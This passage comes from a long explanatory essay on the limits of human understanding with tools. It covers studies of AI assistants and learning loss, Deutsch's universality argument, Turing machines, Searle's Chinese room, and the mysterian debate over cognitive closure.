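| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
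| Had it find or check for errors again and again | 4 | 31 min | 24% |

The seven who asked only about concepts did about as well as the average programmer without the assistant. The tool looks complementary, or at least harmless, for them. But the groups are tiny and people chose their own way of working, so those who asked for explanations might have learned more anyway.

A later trial is consistent with the main result. In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026), 29 people with AI did much better on a programming assessment than 26 without it, but worse on two later quizzes about the material. Immediately after the session, 85 per cent of those who had worked without AI could accurately recall a line of their own program, compared with 48 per cent of those who had used it. At the second quiz, 41 per cent of the AI group could not recall any line, compared with only one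 person in the other group.

Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, found a similar loss with fractions. Some participants could use an assistant based on GPT-5 for a series of problems, then lost it without warning for the last three. They solved 57 per cent of these, compared with 74 per cent for people who had never had the assistant. The comparison was slightly unfair, because people who could not do fractions were more likely to stay in the AI group, where the assistant could get them past the entry requirement. When Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment with an ability test at the start, the gap shrank to 71 per cent against 77 per cent.

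Most of that gap came from people who said they had mainly asked for answers. They solved 65 per cent of the final problems, while those who had asked for hints or clarifications solved 76 per cent, almost the same as people without AI. The groups had done about equally well on the first test, which makes it less likely that the gap arose because weaker people chose to ask for answers, but that test had three easy problems and cannot rule this out. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (Wu, Belem and Fu, 2026) reports the same pattern in logic puzzles, where people who worked more on their own while they had access to AI gained more skill.

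Trials that vary the assistant provide evidence that doesn't depend on people's own choices. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes one by Bastani and colleagues with about 1,000 high-school mathematics students. Those with an ordinary GPT-4 tutor did 48 per cent better on practice problems than students without AI, but 17 per cent worse on a later exam taken without the tutor. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) notes that a version with built-in guidance for learners largely avoided this harm. In another trial, with 968 people, participants practised empathic communication themselves while an AI assessed and guided them, and they improved by nearly one standard deviation on most measures.

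Not every trial finds a loss. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps* (2026) reports that participants kept some of the benefit of an assistant when they answered questions without it, and that earlier use did no harm. But the questions came straight after the task and concerned the same problem. The study does not call the result learning, because participants never had to solve a new problem unaided.

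Very few of these studies can show the effects of years of use. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* mentions a study of several colonoscopy centres, where doctors working without AI found adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, in 28.4 per cent of colonoscopies before the centres adopted AI and 22.4 per cent afterwards. The study was observational, so something other than AI may explain the drop. The trials show fairly clearly that an assistant tends to be competitive when it supplies answers and can be complementary when people still do the reasoning.

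### Steps that nobody can follow

Even a user who asks for explanations at every turn will meet calculations that are too long to go through. Paul Humphreys, a philosopher of science, calls a process *epistemically opaque* to a person who does not know all the steps that matter for whether its result is justified. In *The Philosophical Novelty of Computer Simulation Methods* (2009), he calls a process *essentially* opaque if the person's nature makes it impossible for them to know all those steps. He thinks many computer simulations are essentially opaque to humans.

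On Hutchins's ship, no sailor followed the whole calculation either, but an inspector could have walked round the bridge and checked every part of it. The fastest supercomputers carry out about 10¹⁸ operations a second, so a person checking one operation a second would need more than 30 billion years to check a single second of their work.

Humphreys's definition covers only the steps that matter, and most of those operations can be left to a circuit that engineers have good reason to trust. It can be hard to tell which ones can't. In 1961 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz restarted a weather simulation from a printout, typing 0.506 where the computer had stored 0.506127. The difference seemed negligible, but the new run followed the old one only for a while and then produced completely different weather.

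Lorenz could not have found out why small errors ruin long forecasts by following every step of the arithmetic. He looked for a simpler system that behaved the same way, and in 1963 published one with only three equations. People can use it to explain the problem, although nobody can follow all the arithmetic in a forecast. The computer had revealed the problem and did much of the arithmetic for the simpler system too, but Lorenz had to decide what to leave out.

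Without a simpler account of this kind, a person can still change an input, rerun the simulation and see what happens. This is an epistemic action, like turning a shape in Tetris, and it can answer many questions. The person learns what that one change does, but may have to rerun the simulation to learn what another change would do.

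## Does universal computation mean that a person with tools can understand anything?

Someone who has to rerun a weather model for each new question may still find an explanation later, as Lorenz did. In *The Beginning of Infinity*, Deutsch argues that nothing about human beings can stop them from doing this, provided that there is an explanation to find. His argument has three premises and a conclusion:

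1. Brains and computers are universal, which means that each can carry out any computation that any other computer can, given enough time and memory.
2. People can make up for differences in speed and memory with tools.
3. If people had a limit that no tool could remedy, part of the world would be inexplicable.
4. Therefore people can understand whatever can be explained.

In support of the second premise, Deutsch quotes Einstein as saying "My pencil and I are more clever than I," but Einstein may never have said it. O'Toole (2022), in *My pencil and I are more clever than I*, found a version in a 1965 lecture by the philosopher Karl Popper, who credited it to Einstein, but no direct evidence in Einstein's writings or speeches. The theologian Adolf von Harnack, who died in 1930, used to say much the same about his pen, according to a biography that his daughter published in 1936. Deutsch's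 version suits his argument better than Popper's or Harnack's because it credits the person and the pencil together, rather than the pencil or pen alone.

The third premise is the most doubtful. Deutsch thinks it is arbitrary to believe that only superhumans could explain some part of reality. He writes that people who accept this might as well have kept the Greek myth that spring comes because the goddess Persephone returns from the underworld each year. But something humans cannot explain might still have an explanation that another kind of mind could find. Deutsch has to show that tools would cancel any advantage another mind could have, and for this he relies on the first two premises.

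### Turing's clerk

The first premise goes back to 1936, when a "computer" was a person who did calculations. The mathematician Alan Turing described how such a clerk works. The clerk writes symbols on squared paper, which Turing simplified to a single row of squares, or *tape*. The number of different symbols is finite, because with infinitely many, some would look too alike to tell apart. The clerk can see only a few squares at once and has a limited number of "states of mind", such as remembering to carry a one. At each step, the symbols in view and the state of mind determine what the clerk does next. The clerk may change a symbol or look at a nearby square, and may also change to another state of mind.

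For example, a clerk can add one to a binary number with two rules, starting at the rightmost square. If the square contains a 1, the clerk changes it to 0 and moves one square to the left. If it contains a 0 or is empty, the clerk writes 1 and stops. These rules turn 1011 (eleven) into 1100 (twelve) in three steps.

A machine can follow the same rules if it has an internal setting for each state of mind. Turing argued that such machines could do anything a person could do by following a definite method, as *The Alan Turing Internet Scrapbook* explains. He also showed that a single *universal* machine can carry out the rules of any machine if they are written on its tape as a string of symbols. A person with a pencil can do this too, and is therefore universal in the same sense.

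People can compensate for a small working memory by writing things down. With enough paper, a clerk who sees four squares at a time can compute everything that a clerk who sees forty can, but more slowly.

But the clerk does not have to understand anything. In one version of the argument, Turing imagined a clerk who stops after every step, leaves a note about how to continue, and forgets the work before returning. The calculation still comes out right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* requires that a person be able to carry out an effective method, at least in principle, with only paper and pencil and "no insight or ingenuity". Turing's result is about what people can do without insight, so we cannot use it to determine the limits of their insight.

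Deutsch also needs to show that no brain can do more than a computer. In an essay for the Oxford Martin School, he claims that a program can in principle imitate what any physical object does, in as much detail as anyone likes. In a passage quoted in *David Deutsch on why we don't have AGI yet*, he says this was a guess until he proved it in the 1980s with the quantum theory of computation. If he is right, a computer could imitate an alien's brain as well as a human one.

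### Computing and explaining

A new laptop is universal in Turing's sense, but it doesn't explain anything. Deutsch uses a separate term, *universal explainer*, for a being that can create and understand any explanation that can exist. He claims to have proved the universality of computation, but not that people are universal explainers. In the book, he only tentatively assumes that there are no lesser grades of this ability. In *Creative blocks*, he writes that programmers cannot specify what sets human brains apart in the way they specify everything else a program does.

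Some of Deutsch's admirers are less careful than he is. *David Deutsch Eats Rationalism* derives the claim that people are universal explainers from the Church-Turing thesis alone, which holds that a Turing machine can carry out any effective method. The thesis isn't enough to support that claim, because the same reasoning would make a laptop a universal explainer too.

In *David Deutsch* (2022), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked why artificial minds would not be fundamentally more intelligent than humans. Deutsch dealt with hardware and software separately. Rees thinks that aliens might have hardware adapted to concepts that humans lack. Deutsch replied that any such hardware would still be a computer, connected to the rest of the brain by ordinary signals. He argued that if someone were born without the part of the brain that love depends on, an artificial device could compute the signals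 that part would have sent, and the person could then feel love. He thinks the same would be true of a part for mathematical insight.

He also guessed that an ape's brain could run the program of a human mind if someone could transfer it by making intricate changes to the neurons. On this view, a chimpanzee has the hardware to understand quantum theory but lacks the software. So universal hardware does not guarantee understanding, and Deutsch needs some other reason to think that human software is enough to understand anything.

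Deutsch's reason is that some abilities become universal in a single jump. His book gives the example of numerals. Roman numerals become unwieldy for large numbers, but ten digits and place value let people write any whole number, so no later system could let them write more. He thinks humans made a similar jump in their ability to explain things.

A critic of the book points out that such a system is universal only for whole numbers. It does not provide fractions or the complex numbers needed for quantum mechanics. A shepherd who used numbers only to count sheep would never have noticed they were missing. Similarly, people might be universal only for some range of explanations and have no sign of what lies outside it.

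### The argument about universal learners

People who discuss artificial intelligence on internet forums often use a simpler version of Deutsch's argument. They say humans are *universal learners*, able to learn eventually whatever any other mind can. In their view, animals crossed a threshold somewhere between honeybees and humans by acquiring language and mathematics. The only ideas still too large for people are those that don't fit in working memory, and people can use notebooks and laptops for those. They conclude that a *superintelligence*, an artificial mind far better than any human one, would be faster than people but couldn't learn anything that people couldn't eventually learn.

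"More powerful" is used here in its strict sense from the theory of computation. A machine with a fixed number of states and no tape cannot check that every bracket in a formula has a partner, because it can track nesting only up to a limited depth. Running it faster would not remove that limit. A Turing machine can check brackets nested to any depth by keeping count on its tape. According to the forum argument, humans have this kind of advantage over chimpanzees, but nothing could have it over humans.

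Ants might also have universal hardware, so the defenders need to say what is special about people. They answer that people can learn to follow a program and came up with the idea themselves, while nobody can teach an ant to follow one. This distinguishes people from ants, but it shows only that people can run any program, which Turing had already shown.

Other people in these debates point out that no one has proved that a universal learner is possible, whereas Turing proved that a universal machine is. Some also argue that humans are probably close to the minimum intelligence needed to build civilisations, because they built them almost as soon, in evolutionary terms, as they were clever enough to. One defender accepted this but replied that although we may be the stupidest universal learners, we are still universal learners.

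Another defender said there doesn't seem to be anything a determined person with enough time and equipment could not grasp. Someone replied by asking what people would observe if there were such a thing. Perhaps they would notice problems that they could state but never solve. But people already have long lists of unsolved problems and cannot tell which ones only need more time.

### Running without explaining

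In 1980, the philosopher John Searle described a case in which someone runs a process without understanding it. He imagined himself in a locked room with a rulebook, written in English, for handling Chinese characters. People outside pass in questions in Chinese, and he uses the rules to write replies so good that they think a Chinese speaker is inside, even though he doesn't understand any Chinese.

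The usual reply to Searle is that the system made up of the man, the rulebook and the paper understands Chinese, even if the man alone does not. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rulebook and still not know what the characters meant. Philosophers still disagree about whether the system understands, but Deutsch's argument is about people, and if only the whole system understands Chinese, the man still has not learned any.

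A participant in one of the forum debates gave a mathematical example, the Ackermann function. It takes two whole numbers and has three rules:

- A(0, *n*) = *n* + 1
- A(*m*, 0) = A(*m* − 1, 1)
- A(*m*, *n*) = A(*m* − 1, A(*m*, *n* − 1)), when neither number is zero

To find A(2, 2), a clerk has to apply these rules 27 times to get 7, and could do so perfectly without noticing any pattern. A mathematician who looks for one finds that A(2, *n*) is always 2*n* + 3, so the answer takes one line. The mathematician can also explain how the function grows. Raising the first number from 1 to 2 turns adding into doubling, raising it to 3 gives powers of two, and raising it to 4 gives powers of powers.

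The forum participant thought they could compute A(5, 5) with an infinite notebook and infinite time, but that doing so would have little to do with understanding the result. One can also understand from the pattern why A(5, 5) is so enormous without computing it. Nobody could ever write the number out, since even A(4, 3) has far more digits than the observable universe has atoms.

Deutsch can accept all of this, since he does not equate running a program with explaining it and even relies on the difference. He told Patel that if the laws of physics contained a function that no computer could evaluate, physicists could write it as *f*(*x*) and study its properties. They could still understand the law, even though they couldn't make some predictions. Searle's room and the Ackermann function are therefore good objections to the derivation from the Church-Turing thesis, but not to Deutsch's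 own view.

### Limited paper and limited time

Turing's universal machine has an endless tape, but real machines and people have finite memory. Every real computer is too small to hold some programs. Some critics conclude that no person is universal, and that a large enough shortage of memory amounts to lacking a concept.

When Deutsch says that brains can run any program, he means any program that time and memory allow. He told Patel that no computer could simulate the whole universe, and that many versions of the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through a set of cities, would take people longer than the age of the universe to solve. Patel asked whether there might also be a limit to how much matter, and so how much computation, people could ever use. Deutsch doubts it, but said that any such limit would come from the universe, not from human hardware.

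This is a fair answer to Rees, because any other mind in the universe would have the same limit. It is less helpful to someone who wants to understand a particular process in one lifetime. Memory in a notebook is also different from memory in the head. A kindergartner could learn to carry out a calculation in advanced algebra one symbol at a time, with all the results on paper, and have no idea what the steps were for. More paper would not help the child understand them.

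Deutsch also argues that people could improve their own brains. If someone builds a computer that thinks faster than a brain, he told Patel, people can use the same technology to think just as fast. Patel doubted that anyone could expand a brain so easily or so far. Deutsch may be right that it is possible in principle, but rebuilding a brain goes beyond using tools like pencils and laptops. A person with a rebuilt brain might understand things that the same person could not have understood before, even with the best computer.

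### Who supplies the explanation?

A universal computer can run any program it is given, but an explainer has to come up with the explanation. Deutsch accepts this too. According to the introduction to his essay on artificial minds, he follows Popper in treating scientific theories as "bold conjectures", which scientists test against evidence but do not derive from it.

In principle, a computer could produce every explanation by brute force. Turing described a machine that lists every provable formula of a logical system, and a similar machine could print every possible text. But an alphabet of 30 characters allows about 5 × 10¹⁴⁷ texts of only 100 characters, and someone would still have to recognise the right explanation.

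A person may not have to invent an explanation to understand it. If an artificial mind finds the explanation, the human only has to follow it, as students follow Newton's theory without being able to invent it. Deutsch would call such a machine a person, so on his view this would be two people working together. The human could then understand some things that no human would have thought of, but might not be able to follow every explanation the machine produced.

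Deutsch writes in the Oxford Martin School essay that no brain is yet close to knowing what brains do. He therefore can't show how people invent explanations, which makes it hard to prove that this ability is universal. Instead, he tries to put the burden of proof on those who deny it. He told Patel that no experiment could refute his theory, but that anyone who says something is impossible must explain why. Mathematicians can do this for undecidable propositions by proving that no method settles them all. He thinks that without such an explanation, a claim that some problem is insoluble is no better than a claim that a robot replaced Patel a minute ago.

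In Scientific American's *Is David Deutsch's Vision of Endless Understanding Delusional?*, the journalist John Horgan argues that we should expect our minds to have limits because natural selection designed humans to reproduce, not to understand black holes. This is a reason to doubt that people are universal, but it does not show where any limit is. People have already explained how stars shine, even though doing so did not help their ancestors reproduce.

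Horgan's other example is quantum mechanics, which he says physicists accept because it works, not because it makes sense. Deutsch thinks it makes perfect sense under the *many-worlds interpretation*, in which a particle takes every path open to it, each in a different universe. Horgan replies that hardly any other physicists find this convincing, and asks whether it can still be an explanation. It can, because an explanation can be correct even if few people accept it. But physicists can agree on a calculation for a century and still disagree about what explains the result, and a faster computer would not settle that disagreement.

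### Why do some people fail to learn?

If all people are universal explainers, it is surprising that they differ so much in what they learn. Patel raised this with Deutsch, citing the National Adult Literacy Survey, in which 21 to 24 per cent of Americans were at the lowest level. Patel said these people could not find the expiry date on a driving licence or add up a bank deposit slip, and he asked whether they could explain quantum computing.

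Deutsch answered that they could, apart from those with serious brain defects. He said a quarter of the population is too many for faulty hardware to explain, so the difference must be in what people have learned and want to learn. He gave the example of his friend Brett Hall, who would like to speak Mandarin but will never want it enough to do the work. Some of Deutsch's relatives had to migrate and quickly learned languages they had never expected to speak. He thinks people who can't read a driving licence are in a similar position, and would have to learn much of an unfamiliar culture as well as a skill.

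Patel found it mysterious that people would choose to do badly on tests and accept lower pay. He also said that the IQ scores of identical twins raised in different families have a correlation of about 0.8, roughly the same as one person's scores on two different days. Deutsch suggested that the twins might share some feature, such as an aspect of their appearance, that leads adults to treat them alike without realising it. Patel objected that researchers have never identified such a feature, although parents would have to respond to it reliably.

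Deutsch's reply is weak by his own standards, because an unknown cause could account for almost any result. But the twin studies concern differences in test scores, and a person with a low score might learn the same things more slowly. The studies therefore do not show that anyone is incapable of understanding quantum computing.

The forum debates reached a similar point. In one, a critic asked at what IQ people become universal learners, and why ten points less would make such a difference. In another, a defender claimed that nearly everyone in the discussion could learn any concept that the mathematician Terence Tao understands, though it would take them longer. He asked them to imagine having no purpose in life but to understand one of Tao's theorems, with all their needs met and experts to answer their questions. Nobody has tried this, and people who join such discussions may not be typical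 learners. A person who would need 300 years to learn something and a person who could never learn it would do equally badly on every test that anyone could give them.

### How long it would take by hand

Much of the difficulty is time, as the output of a large language model shows. A language model is a neural network that produces text one *token* at a time, each a word or part of a word. Suppose it has 100 billion parameters, nearly all of them weights, and uses each one once per token. Producing one token then takes about 200 billion operations, half of them multiplications and half additions.

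A clerk who took ten seconds over each operation would need about 63,000 years without a break to produce one token. Ten seconds is probably too fast. Turing's *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950) includes an imaginary conversation with a pause of about 30 seconds for adding 34957 to 70764. At that speed, the token would take 190,000 years. The answer given in the conversation is also too small by 100. A clerk who made one mistake in every thousand operations would make 200 million mistakes while producing the token.

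A computer that does a trillion operations a second needs a fifth of a second for the same arithmetic. Deutsch's second premise is therefore correct for running the network, and the computer makes up the whole difference. The clerk's written calculations would fill four billion pages at 50 operations to a page. Someone who read them all would know how each number came from earlier ones, but might have no idea why the network produced that word rather than another. The person with the computer gets the same word and can print the same pages, so they might not understand why either.

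The person with the computer can also change a word in the question and see the new result at once, whereas the clerk would need another 63,000 years. After a few thousand changes, the person may notice a pattern and think of an explanation. The computer makes this much more likely but doesn't guarantee it, because the explanation may require a concept the person doesn't have.

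## Could some things stay closed to human minds whatever tools they have?

Someone who runs a neural network thousands of times and still can't explain its output may lack a concept that another person will supply later. Some philosophers think humans will never form certain concepts, because our minds are not built to. According to Colin McGinn's *Mysterianism Revisited* (2014), the philosopher Owen Flanagan named this group the *new mysterians*, which made them sound like mystics. McGinn and the linguist Noam Chomsky, its best-known members, think the missing answers are natural, so Deutsch's charge that closure appeals to the supernatural does not fit their view.

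### From limited minds to closed questions

Chomsky divides unanswered questions into *problems*, which human minds are equipped to solve, and *mysteries*, which they are not. In *Science, Mind, and Limits of Understanding* (2014), he calls the existence of mysteries a truism for anyone who accepts modern biology. The genes that enable a human embryo to grow arms and legs also prevent it from growing wings, and he expects mental abilities to be limited in the same way. Rats cannot learn to run a maze whose solution depends on prime numbers, however much training they get, because they lack the concept. Humans may be able to solve questions that are mysteries for rats, and some other intelligence might find our mysteries simple.

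The philosopher Jerry Fodor reached a similar conclusion about all minds, whether or not they evolved. In *The Modularity of Mind* (1983), he used the term *epistemic boundedness* for the idea that the mind's built-in structure limits which problems people can solve, and so what they can know. Anything that learns must have some built-in structure, and Fodor found it hard to see how that structure could fail to limit what the learner can believe.

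Both arguments have roughly the same form:

1. Human minds have a definite structure.
2. This structure limits the thoughts that people can have.
3. Therefore some truths about the world are beyond them.

The psychologist Steven Pinker expects the same, for an evolutionary reason like Horgan's. He adds that natural selection is too efficient to produce brainpower that our ancestors did not need.

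### McGinn on consciousness

Chomsky and Fodor did not claim to know exactly which questions are closed, but McGinn proposed one in *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* (1989). He argued that some natural property of the brain, which he called P, explains how the brain produces conscious experience, but that human minds are "cognitively closed" to P, meaning that people can never form a concept of it.

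McGinn considered two places to look for P. The first is experience itself. By paying attention to a pain, a person can learn what it feels like but not how it depends on the brain. The second is the brain, which scientists study through their senses. The senses present things in space, and McGinn thinks that no arrangement of things in space could make it clear why there is experience. An arrangement in space can make the liquidity of water clear, because the liquid and its molecules are both in space and we can see how the molecules make up the liquid.

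Scientists also have concepts of things they cannot perceive, but McGinn thinks they usually get these by extending what they do perceive, for example by thinking of a molecule as a very small object. He argues that bolder guesses would not help either, because physical observations never require anything but a physical explanation. Someone who studied only the brain would have no reason to introduce consciousness, and so no reason to introduce the property that explains it.

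If McGinn is right, extra speed and memory would not help people understand how the brain produces consciousness. He says that descendants with much larger frontal lobes would be just as puzzled, as long as they formed their concepts from perception and introspection. P, the property of the brain that explains consciousness, might even be fairly simple. *Too hard for our kind of mind*, a review in the London Review of Books, describes the possibility that people are "smart in the wrong way".

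McGinn's argument has two gaps. First, he examines introspection and brain science separately, but a scientist can combine them by scanning people's brains while they report what they feel. The link between the reports and the scans is not purely physical data, so his rule about physical explanations doesn't cover it. Second, he admits that mathematical concepts do not seem to depend on perception or introspection, and he uses this to imagine a very different mind, perhaps God's, that could solve the problem by pure reasoning. But human physicists already describe matter with mathematical concepts that nobody got by looking at it, and he does not show why a theory of consciousness could not use such concepts too.

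The philosopher Daniel Dennett thought McGinn had given up without looking. McGinn wanted concepts that belong neither to experience nor to the brain's physical hardware. In *The Brain and its Boundaries*, Dennett (1991) replied that cognitive scientists were already developing such concepts when they described the mind at the level of software. He counted seven uses of "seem" in two crucial pages of McGinn's argument, each introducing a claim that a cognitive scientist would dispute. Dennett's complaint about McGinn's method is fair, but it doesn't show that a description of software explains why anyone feels anything, which is what McGinn wanted to know.

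### Does a limit on thoughts limit what they can be about?

People might be able to think about everything in some way, even if they cannot have every possible thought. Vlerick (2014), in *Biological constraints do not entail cognitive closure*, accepts that biology limits human thought but denies that closure follows. He thinks the mysterians confuse a representation with the thing it represents. Suppose one creature locates points on a map by two coordinates, and another divides the map into frames, each frame into smaller frames, and so on. Each may be unable to use the other's method, but both can pick out the same point with the same precision.

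Vlerick also argues that the mysterians judge the mind without its tools. McGinn wrote that people are good at walking, worse at swimming, and should not even attempt to fly, but Vlerick points out that people fly in aeroplanes. In the eighteenth century, Immanuel Kant held that the human mind could only think of space and time as absolute and independent of each other. Using mathematics, Einstein developed a theory in which they are neither. Tools can therefore change how people reason as well as how much they can remember.

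This means that limits on what we can think do not imply that some truths are beyond our reach. Pérez (2005), in *Mysteries and Scandals*, similarly argues that even if our minds are made of specialised modules, as McGinn supposes, they need not be closed to any of his questions. But closure remains possible, as Vlerick himself says.

His examples also show how little someone needs to know to pick something out. A colour-blind man can learn which objects are red by asking his wife, and a chemist can identify acids with litmus paper. Neither needs to know what makes a thing red or acidic. Similarly, a creature that always divides its frames into ten can get as close as it likes to the point a third of the way across the map. But the creature might not notice what is special about the point, because its description would begin 3, 3, 3 and never end. Two representations of the same thing can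 differ in how much they help someone explain it.

### Walls and swamps

Boudry and colleagues, including Vlerick, took the reply further by dividing closure in the same way they divide understanding. Under *representational closure*, people could never get an accurate theory, and under *imaginative closure*, they could get one but never find it intuitive. They think McGinn claims representational closure but gives evidence only for imaginative closure, such as his remark that his head spins when he thinks about the mind and the brain. This criticism is partly unfair, because his argument about perception and introspection is meant to show that people could not form the theory at all. But that argument also depends on what he can imagine finding in a brain.

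They then ask which tools would have to fail for a mystery to stay beyond human understanding. People can use writing, mathematics, instruments, computers and one another's knowledge, and can combine them in new ways. They can also build one metaphor on another. Newton made planetary orbits easier to picture by comparing a planet to a cannonball fired from a high mountain. Once people were used to orbits, Ernest Rutherford could explain the atom by comparing its electrons to planets. Physicists later gave up that picture, but it had helped them reach a better one.

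Boudry and colleagues illustrate how hard it is to predict what tools will do by imagining alien anthropologists who visit the earth 40,000 years ago. The aliens note that humans evolved among medium-sized objects moving slowly in weak gravity, and conclude that humans will never understand curved space-time. The aliens would have been wrong, even though human biology has hardly changed since. The story gives good reason to distrust predictions based only on where a species evolved. It is weaker evidence that nothing is closed to human minds, because people can list the concepts they eventually formed but not the ones they never will.

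If there is a limit, Boudry and colleagues expect it to feel like a swamp, where each step takes more effort than the last but no step is impossible. This is a *soft limit*, as opposed to a *hard limit*, which stops progress at a definite point like a wall. The physicist Max Planck noticed something like a soft limit when he wrote that every advance in science makes the next one harder.

A swamp can still keep people from reaching their destination. Suppose a walker covers one kilometre on the first day and then half the previous day's distance each day. The walker never stops but never gets two kilometres from the start. Another walker covers one kilometre on the first day, half a kilometre on the second, a third on the third, and so on. This walker will eventually pass any point, but needs 12,367 days, or nearly 34 years, to cover ten kilometres. Both walkers slow down as if in a swamp,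 and for a long time it would be hard to tell from their pace which of them could reach a distant destination.

### Quantum mechanics without a picture

Quantum mechanics is the best example of a theory that people can use but not picture. In one experiment, a half-silvered mirror gives a photon, a particle of light, two possible routes. Ordinary mirrors bring the routes together at a second half-silvered mirror, with a detector on each side. If the routes have suitable lengths, every photon arrives at detector A and none at detector B. If someone blocks one route, half the photons hit the obstacle, a quarter arrive at A, and a quarter at B. Blocking a route therefore causes some photons to arrive at B, where none arrived when both routes were open.

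Physicists can predict this with simple arithmetic. Each route contributes an amplitude of size ½ at each detector. At A the two contributions have the same sign and add up to 1, and at B they have opposite signs and cancel. Squaring these totals gives probabilities of 1 at A and 0 at B. With one route blocked, each detector has one contribution of size ½, which gives a probability of ¼.

A person who can do this calculation can also predict the effects of other changes. For example, lengthening one route by half a wavelength would change the signs, and all the photons would arrive at B. But it is very hard to imagine what a photon does on the way. If it takes one route, it is unclear how an obstacle on the other could affect it.

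Experts can improve their intuition in some areas. Heisenberg's uncertainty principle limits how precisely a particle can have both a position and a momentum, and Boudry and colleagues recommend thinking of it as a fact about waves. A very short sound has no definite pitch, because it takes several vibrations to establish one. Similarly, a wave confined to a small space has no definite wavelength, and in quantum mechanics the wavelength determines the momentum.

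Physicists can also replace amplitudes with *Wigner functions*, which give the same predictions and look more like ordinary probabilities, except that they can be negative. Someone uncomfortable with one description can try the other, but neither is much like anything in everyday life.

Boudry and colleagues use quantum mechanics as an example against the mysterians. If human minds are closed to the quantum world, then closure doesn't prevent accurate science. If they aren't, then being baffled by consciousness is weak evidence of closure, since quantum mechanics baffles people too. McGinn suggested in a footnote that the more arcane parts of quantum theory may lie just within what humans can understand. He would therefore have to say that human minds aren't closed to the quantum world, and rely on his other arguments for closure about consciousness.

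But the example is also a problem for Boudry and colleagues. They say that physicists represent the quantum world accurately, but also that physicists treat their descriptions as tools for calculating probabilities and don't try to agree on a true picture of a quantum state. A description that gives accurate probabilities may leave out what the photon does. If so, people have access to the results of experiments but perhaps not to the process behind them.

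Chomsky thinks physicists accepted a similar loss in Newton's time. Galileo and his successors considered a thing intelligible only if a craftsman could, in principle, build a machine that worked the same way, with parts that pushed one another. Newton's gravity acts between bodies that don't touch, and Newton himself found this absurd. Later physicists got used to the idea. In Chomsky's view, they stopped trying to make the world intelligible and settled for intelligible theories about it.

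Someone who knows Newton's law can still say that the earth would pull the moon a quarter as strongly at twice the distance, and can explain the tides. This counts as explaining, even if nobody can picture how gravity crosses empty space. In Einstein's later theory of 1915, matter curves the space and time around it, and changes in the curvature spread no faster than light, so bodies no longer act on one another directly from a distance. Galileo's craftsman couldn't build that either, but the theory answers a question that David Hume had expected to remain obscure for ever.

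Whether people can understand quantum mechanics depends on what they want to explain. Physicists can explain the pattern of photons at the detectors, because they can say how it would change under different conditions, but they do not yet agree on an explanation of what happens between the mirrors.

### What would prove that a question is closed?

Boudry and colleagues demand that anyone who calls something a mystery show that no possible combination of tools, including tools nobody has invented, would bring people closer to solving it. Nobody could check the endless combinations one by one, but a short proof can sometimes rule out infinitely many at once. Suppose someone has only the numbers 4 and 6 and may add or subtract them as often as they like. They can make 2, 10, 100 and many other numbers, but never 7, because adding and subtracting even numbers always gives an even number.

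Chomsky makes the same point against Deutsch. English has infinitely many sentences, but none of them are Greek. Likewise, the search for better explanations may go on forever and still miss something.

To meet the demand, a mysterian would have to find a feature that all human thoughts share, just as all sums of 4s and 6s are even, and show that the answer lacks it. McGinn later tried this. He proposed that people understand things only by breaking them into basic elements and finding the rules that combine them, as a grammar combines words into sentences. He then claimed that conscious states are not combinations of brain parts in this way.

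Vlerick replies that sciences based on statistics, such as epidemiology, do not seem to fit the proposal. An epidemiologist can find out that smoking causes cancer without knowing how smoke affects a cell. Vlerick's more important objection is that nobody knows how future tools will change the way people reason. The proof about even numbers was correct for a person who had only 4 and 6. If that person also gets a 5, they can subtract 4 from it to make 1, and then make every whole number.

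The demand is fair to McGinn, because he made a definite claim. According to Closer To Truth's *McGinn's Ultimate Mystery*, he wrote in 2000 that human intelligence would never explain the bond between mind and brain. Boudry and colleagues add that he would need to know a great deal about consciousness to be sure of this, which is hard to reconcile with calling it a mystery. They overstate the difficulty, because one fact can be enough. For example, knowing that a number is odd is enough to show that no sum of 4s and 6s will equal it. McGinn would need to know one such fact about the explanation of the bond between mind and brain, and he has not established one.

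The demand has much less force against Chomsky and Fodor, who say that some questions must be closed to human minds but don't say which, so there is no particular mystery to test against the tools. They haven't proved that such questions exist, and their opponents haven't proved that they don't, so the lack of proof favors neither side. Boudry and colleagues concede that some parts of reality may never be represented and some theories never fully understood. They call pessimism premature, which is a reason to keep trying but doesn't guarantee success.

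### Could people ask a question they can never answer?

Dennett doubts that a question would bother anyone if its answer were closed to them. McGinn illustrated closure with a monkey, which cannot form the concept of an electron. Dennett replied that electrons don't baffle the monkey, because it can't understand the questions about them any more than the answers. People do understand the questions about consciousness. Dennett asked McGinn for a real example of a creature that can definitely understand a question but could never understand the answer.

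McGinn described an imaginary mind that can form ideas only by copying what it has perceived. Such a mind could notice that a gas presses harder on its container when heated, and wonder why. It could never think of the answer, because the answer involves molecules too small to perceive. The example shows that the idea of a mind that can ask a question but never think of its answer makes sense, but not that any real creature is in that position.

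Dennett also suggested that language makes closure less likely. Chomsky and Fodor agree that people can parse an unlimited number of grammatical sentences, so perhaps people could understand the sentences that best express the solution to a problem. But a person can parse a sentence without understanding it. Most English speakers can pick out the verb in "the amplitudes cancel at the second detector" but could not say what the sentence means.

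Some limits would leave people able to ask a question and understand the answer, but not to find it themselves. *Epistemic boundedness* (1993) notes that a mind can be limited in its stock of concepts and also in *abduction*, which is reasoning from evidence to a hypothesis that would explain it. If people would never think of the right hypothesis, a machine or an alien that did could tell them. Tools could not help in this way if the hypothesis needed a concept that people could not learn even from a teacher.

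A rat in Chomsky's maze can't ask anything about prime numbers, but it can be hungry and fail to find the food. People who lack a concept might likewise notice a pattern, record it and fail to explain it, without knowing that they couldn't ask the right question. A machine might give them correct predictions, much as a trainer could lead the rat to the food every time, but the rat would still be lost in the next maze without the trainer.

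## Are there processes that have no short explanation?

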